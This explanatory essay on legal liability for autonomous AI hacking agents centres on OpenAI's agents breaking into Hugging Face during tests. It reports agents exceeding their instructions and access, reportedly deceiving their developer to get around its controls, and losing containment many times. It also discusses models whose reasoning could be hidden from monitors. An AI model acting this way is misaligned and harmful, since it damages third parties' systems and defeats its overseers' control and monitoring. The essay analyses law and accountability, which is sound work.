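When an AI agent attacks without being told to, the organisation running it may be easy to identify, but intent is harder to establish. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* The law also puts duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI to obey the law, as the law currently stands, to telling a cow to obey it. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court took a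 similar view, that an agent can't violate hacking law but the people behind it might.

The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained that employee perfectly. But an AI agent isn't an employee, so a victim has to show that the company or its staff did something wrong.

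Cohen and colleagues think that one part of the CFAA might fit, the part covering someone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access still has to be intentional, and OpenAI had told its agents to use only the flaw they were given. The Morris case doesn't solve this problem, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers.

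Other cases show how hard it is to hold a company criminally liable. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes the prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors said executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and not the company. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour, following about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. Ignoring specific warnings seems to count for more than knowing in general that a technology is dangerous.

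A civil claim for negligence is more promising. The victim would have to show what reasonable care required, that the company fell short, and that this failure caused the harm. The most useful evidence would be records of the decision to remove safeguards, the risk assessment behind it, and the handling of earlier alerts. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every such decision beforehand, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence. But the same analysis can also show that the company knew about the danger and went ahead anyway.

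Weil, writing soon after OpenAI's admission, thought its precautions were not obviously careless. OpenAI has since disclosed the June alert, after which it let the tests continue, so that judgment now looks more doubtful. The law professor Ryan Calo predicts in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that future defendants will find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

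Liability also depends on victims knowing they have a claim and wanting to bring it. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and two of those organisations hadn't noticed. Hugging Face knew who was responsible, and OpenAI could afford to pay, but the head of Hugging Face said on 31 July that the company would not sue for now.

Weil would make developers strictly liable, as the law does for people who keep wild animals or use explosives. Bills in New York and Rhode Island would apply strict liability when a model does something that would be wrongful if a human did it, if neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended it or was negligent. Weil also suggests punitive damages when a company takes a risk of harm too large to insure.

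US Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence in Britain to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of cyberattack, which the drafters of the 1990 computer misuse law did not have in mind.

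### Developers and hosts whose customers attack

When a customer uses a model for crime, American prosecutors who charge the company that developed or hosted it with aiding the crime generally have to prove that the company meant the crime to succeed. Just Security illustrates this requirement with two cases. Staff at the website Backpage edited prostitution adverts and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators, and several executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

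An AI company that treats a criminal like any other customer looks much more like FedEx than Backpage. Internal messages, features designed for criminals, or advice on avoiding detection could make it look more like Backpage. A record of a customer's requests shows what the customer wanted, and at most that the company knew about it. Knowledge alone is usually not enough to make the company an accomplice, so it has little reason to fear keeping logs. Deliberately avoiding the facts is risky, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

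Civil courts may be more willing to divide responsibility. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior suggests that AI developers should often bear most of it, and that companies that host or deploy a model should bear some if their choices contributed to the harm. For a company that rents out computers, the relevant records would include complaints about a customer and how quickly the company responded.

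The main evidence about the developer of an open-weight model would come from tests before release, because the developer can't watch what happens afterwards. Riegler and colleagues note that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone with a better harness may get more out of it. They want developers to publish their test conditions along with the results. A victim could use those records to show what the developer knew, but would still have to link the model to the attack.

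### The builder of the harness

Riegler and colleagues would require whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to assess its offensive capability. In their experiment, that was the harness builder. Several EU laws already base duties on control. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check the components they build into a product, including free software, although its main rules apply only from December 2027. The revised Product Liability Directive can treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

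The AI Act's main roles are provider, deployer, distributor and importer. Riegler and colleagues find that someone who builds a harness around another company's model doesn't clearly fit any of them. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Building a harness uses no training computing, even if the harness makes the model far better at hacking.

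Riegler and colleagues give three reasons why the law may not adequately cover harness builders, even if anyone who puts an AI system into service is a provider. First, a harness for in-house testing may never go on the market or into service in the legal sense. Second, the rule on modifications covers changes to a system that is already high-risk, and an open-weight model may not be one. Third, the duties of companies that build on general-purpose models are fairly light and mostly concern information, not testing for offensive capability.

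Their first answer is weaker than it looks, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. High-risk status is a harder problem, because hacking as such is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A harness builder could clearly be a provider and still have no duty to test for hacking. Adding "harness builder" to the list of roles would not close this gap unless lawmakers also added hacking to the list of high-risk uses.

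In a lawsuit, the harness's version history and test results would help show what its builder knew it could do. Whether the builder was negligent would depend on who was likely to get the harness and what warnings or limits came with it. A prosecutor would again need evidence that the builder meant to help criminals. Riegler and colleagues intend an assessment duty for evaluators, companies that combine models with other software, and buyers, and do not expect attackers to comply with it. They therefore call assessment and restriction "complements rather than substitutes", and think restriction is still necessary for people who ignore the rules.

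### Duties that already have dates

Lawmakers have also created duties that do not depend on a victim going to court.

| Law | Main duty relevant here | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess risks and report serious incidents without undue delay | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Record events automatically, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
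| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software, without proof of fault | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

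The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including the logging requirement, in its 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus. That requirement is the closest thing in the table to the infrastructure that supporters of accountability want, but even when it applies, it will not cover most hacking agents. The Commission can already enforce the rules for the largest general-purpose models against their developers. Since August, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability, so it can use an incident report as grounds for restriction.

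The Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. It could help a patient injured when attackers exploit a defect in hospital software, and the software company couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, can presume that its product was defective, which gives companies a good reason to keep records. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

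California's and New York's laws both target developers of the most powerful models, and their definitions exclude some serious incidents. Under California's law as enacted, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, but it might still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that. A reporting rule that covered any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would be much easier to apply.

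Congress has made less progress. A 2024 House bill on voluntary reporting of AI incidents lapsed when that Congress ended. A 2022 federal law provides for incident reports from operators of critical infrastructure, so it applies mainly to victims. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether to hold AI companies liable under the CFAA, consumer-protection rules or a new federal law. The Hawley–Murphy bill would extend hacking law, which is different from requiring companies to report incidents.

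### California's case against OpenAI

State officials began using older laws while Congress debated. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, which is a sensible first step when a company may routinely delete logs. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding more information.

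California went further and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by giving the public misleading assurances about its testing while failing to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

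California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named, the penalty would be only $400,000. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

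OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

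California sued OpenAI after the break-in, mainly for failing to prevent it. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The nuisance claim concerns a continuing danger, so the state does not have to rest its case on the damage to Hugging Face. If the state wins, the court could require monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The earlier losses of control also bear on whether the attack was foreseeable, since any that happened before July could have warned OpenAI.

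Under much of liability law, accountability is partly a way of requiring prevention from companies within a court's reach, even though the court usually gets involved only after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the court asks which precautions the defendant should have taken before the accident. Under strict liability, the court doesn't ask that question, but the rule is still meant to make precautions worth paying for.

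### Investigation by invitation

California's dispute over documents raises the question of who can insist on seeing a company's records. AI companies have recently given outsiders more access voluntarily. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

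These agreements are better than calling in investigators after a disaster, because the evaluators already know the company and can notice problems early. But the companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms. In METR's summer investigation at OpenAI, the agreed scope left out the company's safeguards and its response, which are central to California's case.

Aviation investigators can examine an accident without the company's consent. In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident and preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board can issue subpoenas, and the manufacturer can contribute expertise but doesn't decide what the investigators may examine. International rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of such investigations, and American law bars the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies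 therefore have less reason to fight the board's conclusions, though a victim's lawyers must prove their case with other evidence.

An AI equivalent of an air accident investigator could examine why safeguards failed at any company it had power over, without waiting for a victim to sue. It would need staff who could analyse millions of log entries and protect trade secrets, and companies would probably dispute which incidents were serious enough to investigate. But compulsory air accident investigation relies on rules that apply before takeoff, which require airlines to have licences and large aircraft to carry recorders. Someone who downloads a model to a private computer needs no licence and has no recorder for investigators to recover.

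### Insurance and its exclusions

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance from the time they start using a model internally, because agents can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did. But many insurers are trying to limit their exposure. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies, which would deny coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

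If a company buys an insurance policy that excludes AI, its victims may be less likely to be paid, and the insurer has less reason to ask how the company tests its agents. Insurers could instead cover AI but require measures such as isolated test environments and logs held by an outside party. They would first need enough data on past incidents to set a price, so compulsory incident reporting could make insurance easier to obtain.

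Attribution can also decide whether a victim's insurer pays. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks and to explain how the parties will attribute an attack to a state. If an attacker uses a widely available model, the insurer and the policyholder could disagree about who was responsible, even if neither expects to see the attacker in court.

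### Models whose reasoning nobody can read

Some of the best evidence about OpenAI's agents came from the reasoning they wrote out in words, known as a chain of thought. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can monitor this reasoning and intervene if a model expresses a worrying intention. Future models might reason more in numbers that people can't read, or training might teach them to write text that hides how they reached a decision. Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

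If the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case had been unreadable, investigators would still have had the commands and the instructions, but they would have known much less about why the agents attacked. It would also have been harder to show that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, because there would have been fewer warnings to read. A company could therefore benefit in court from building a model it understood less well, unless the court treated running such a model without other safeguards as careless in itself.

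Courts may be able to address this problem by inferring fault from the circumstances. Lior compares it to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may not need to examine the car's data to find fault. If an agent with its safeguards off breaks into a stranger's server, a court might likewise infer that its operator failed to contain it. The agent's reasons would matter even less under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

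Losing a readable account of what an agent was trying to do would probably matter most when several companies could be at fault. Suppose a security firm's agent strays from a client's network into a neighbouring hospital's. The commands it ran might be equally consistent with a badly written instruction, a faulty harness or a model that ignored its limits. Without the account, the security firm, the harness builder and the model developer could each blame the others, and the hospital would have to work out which of them to sue.
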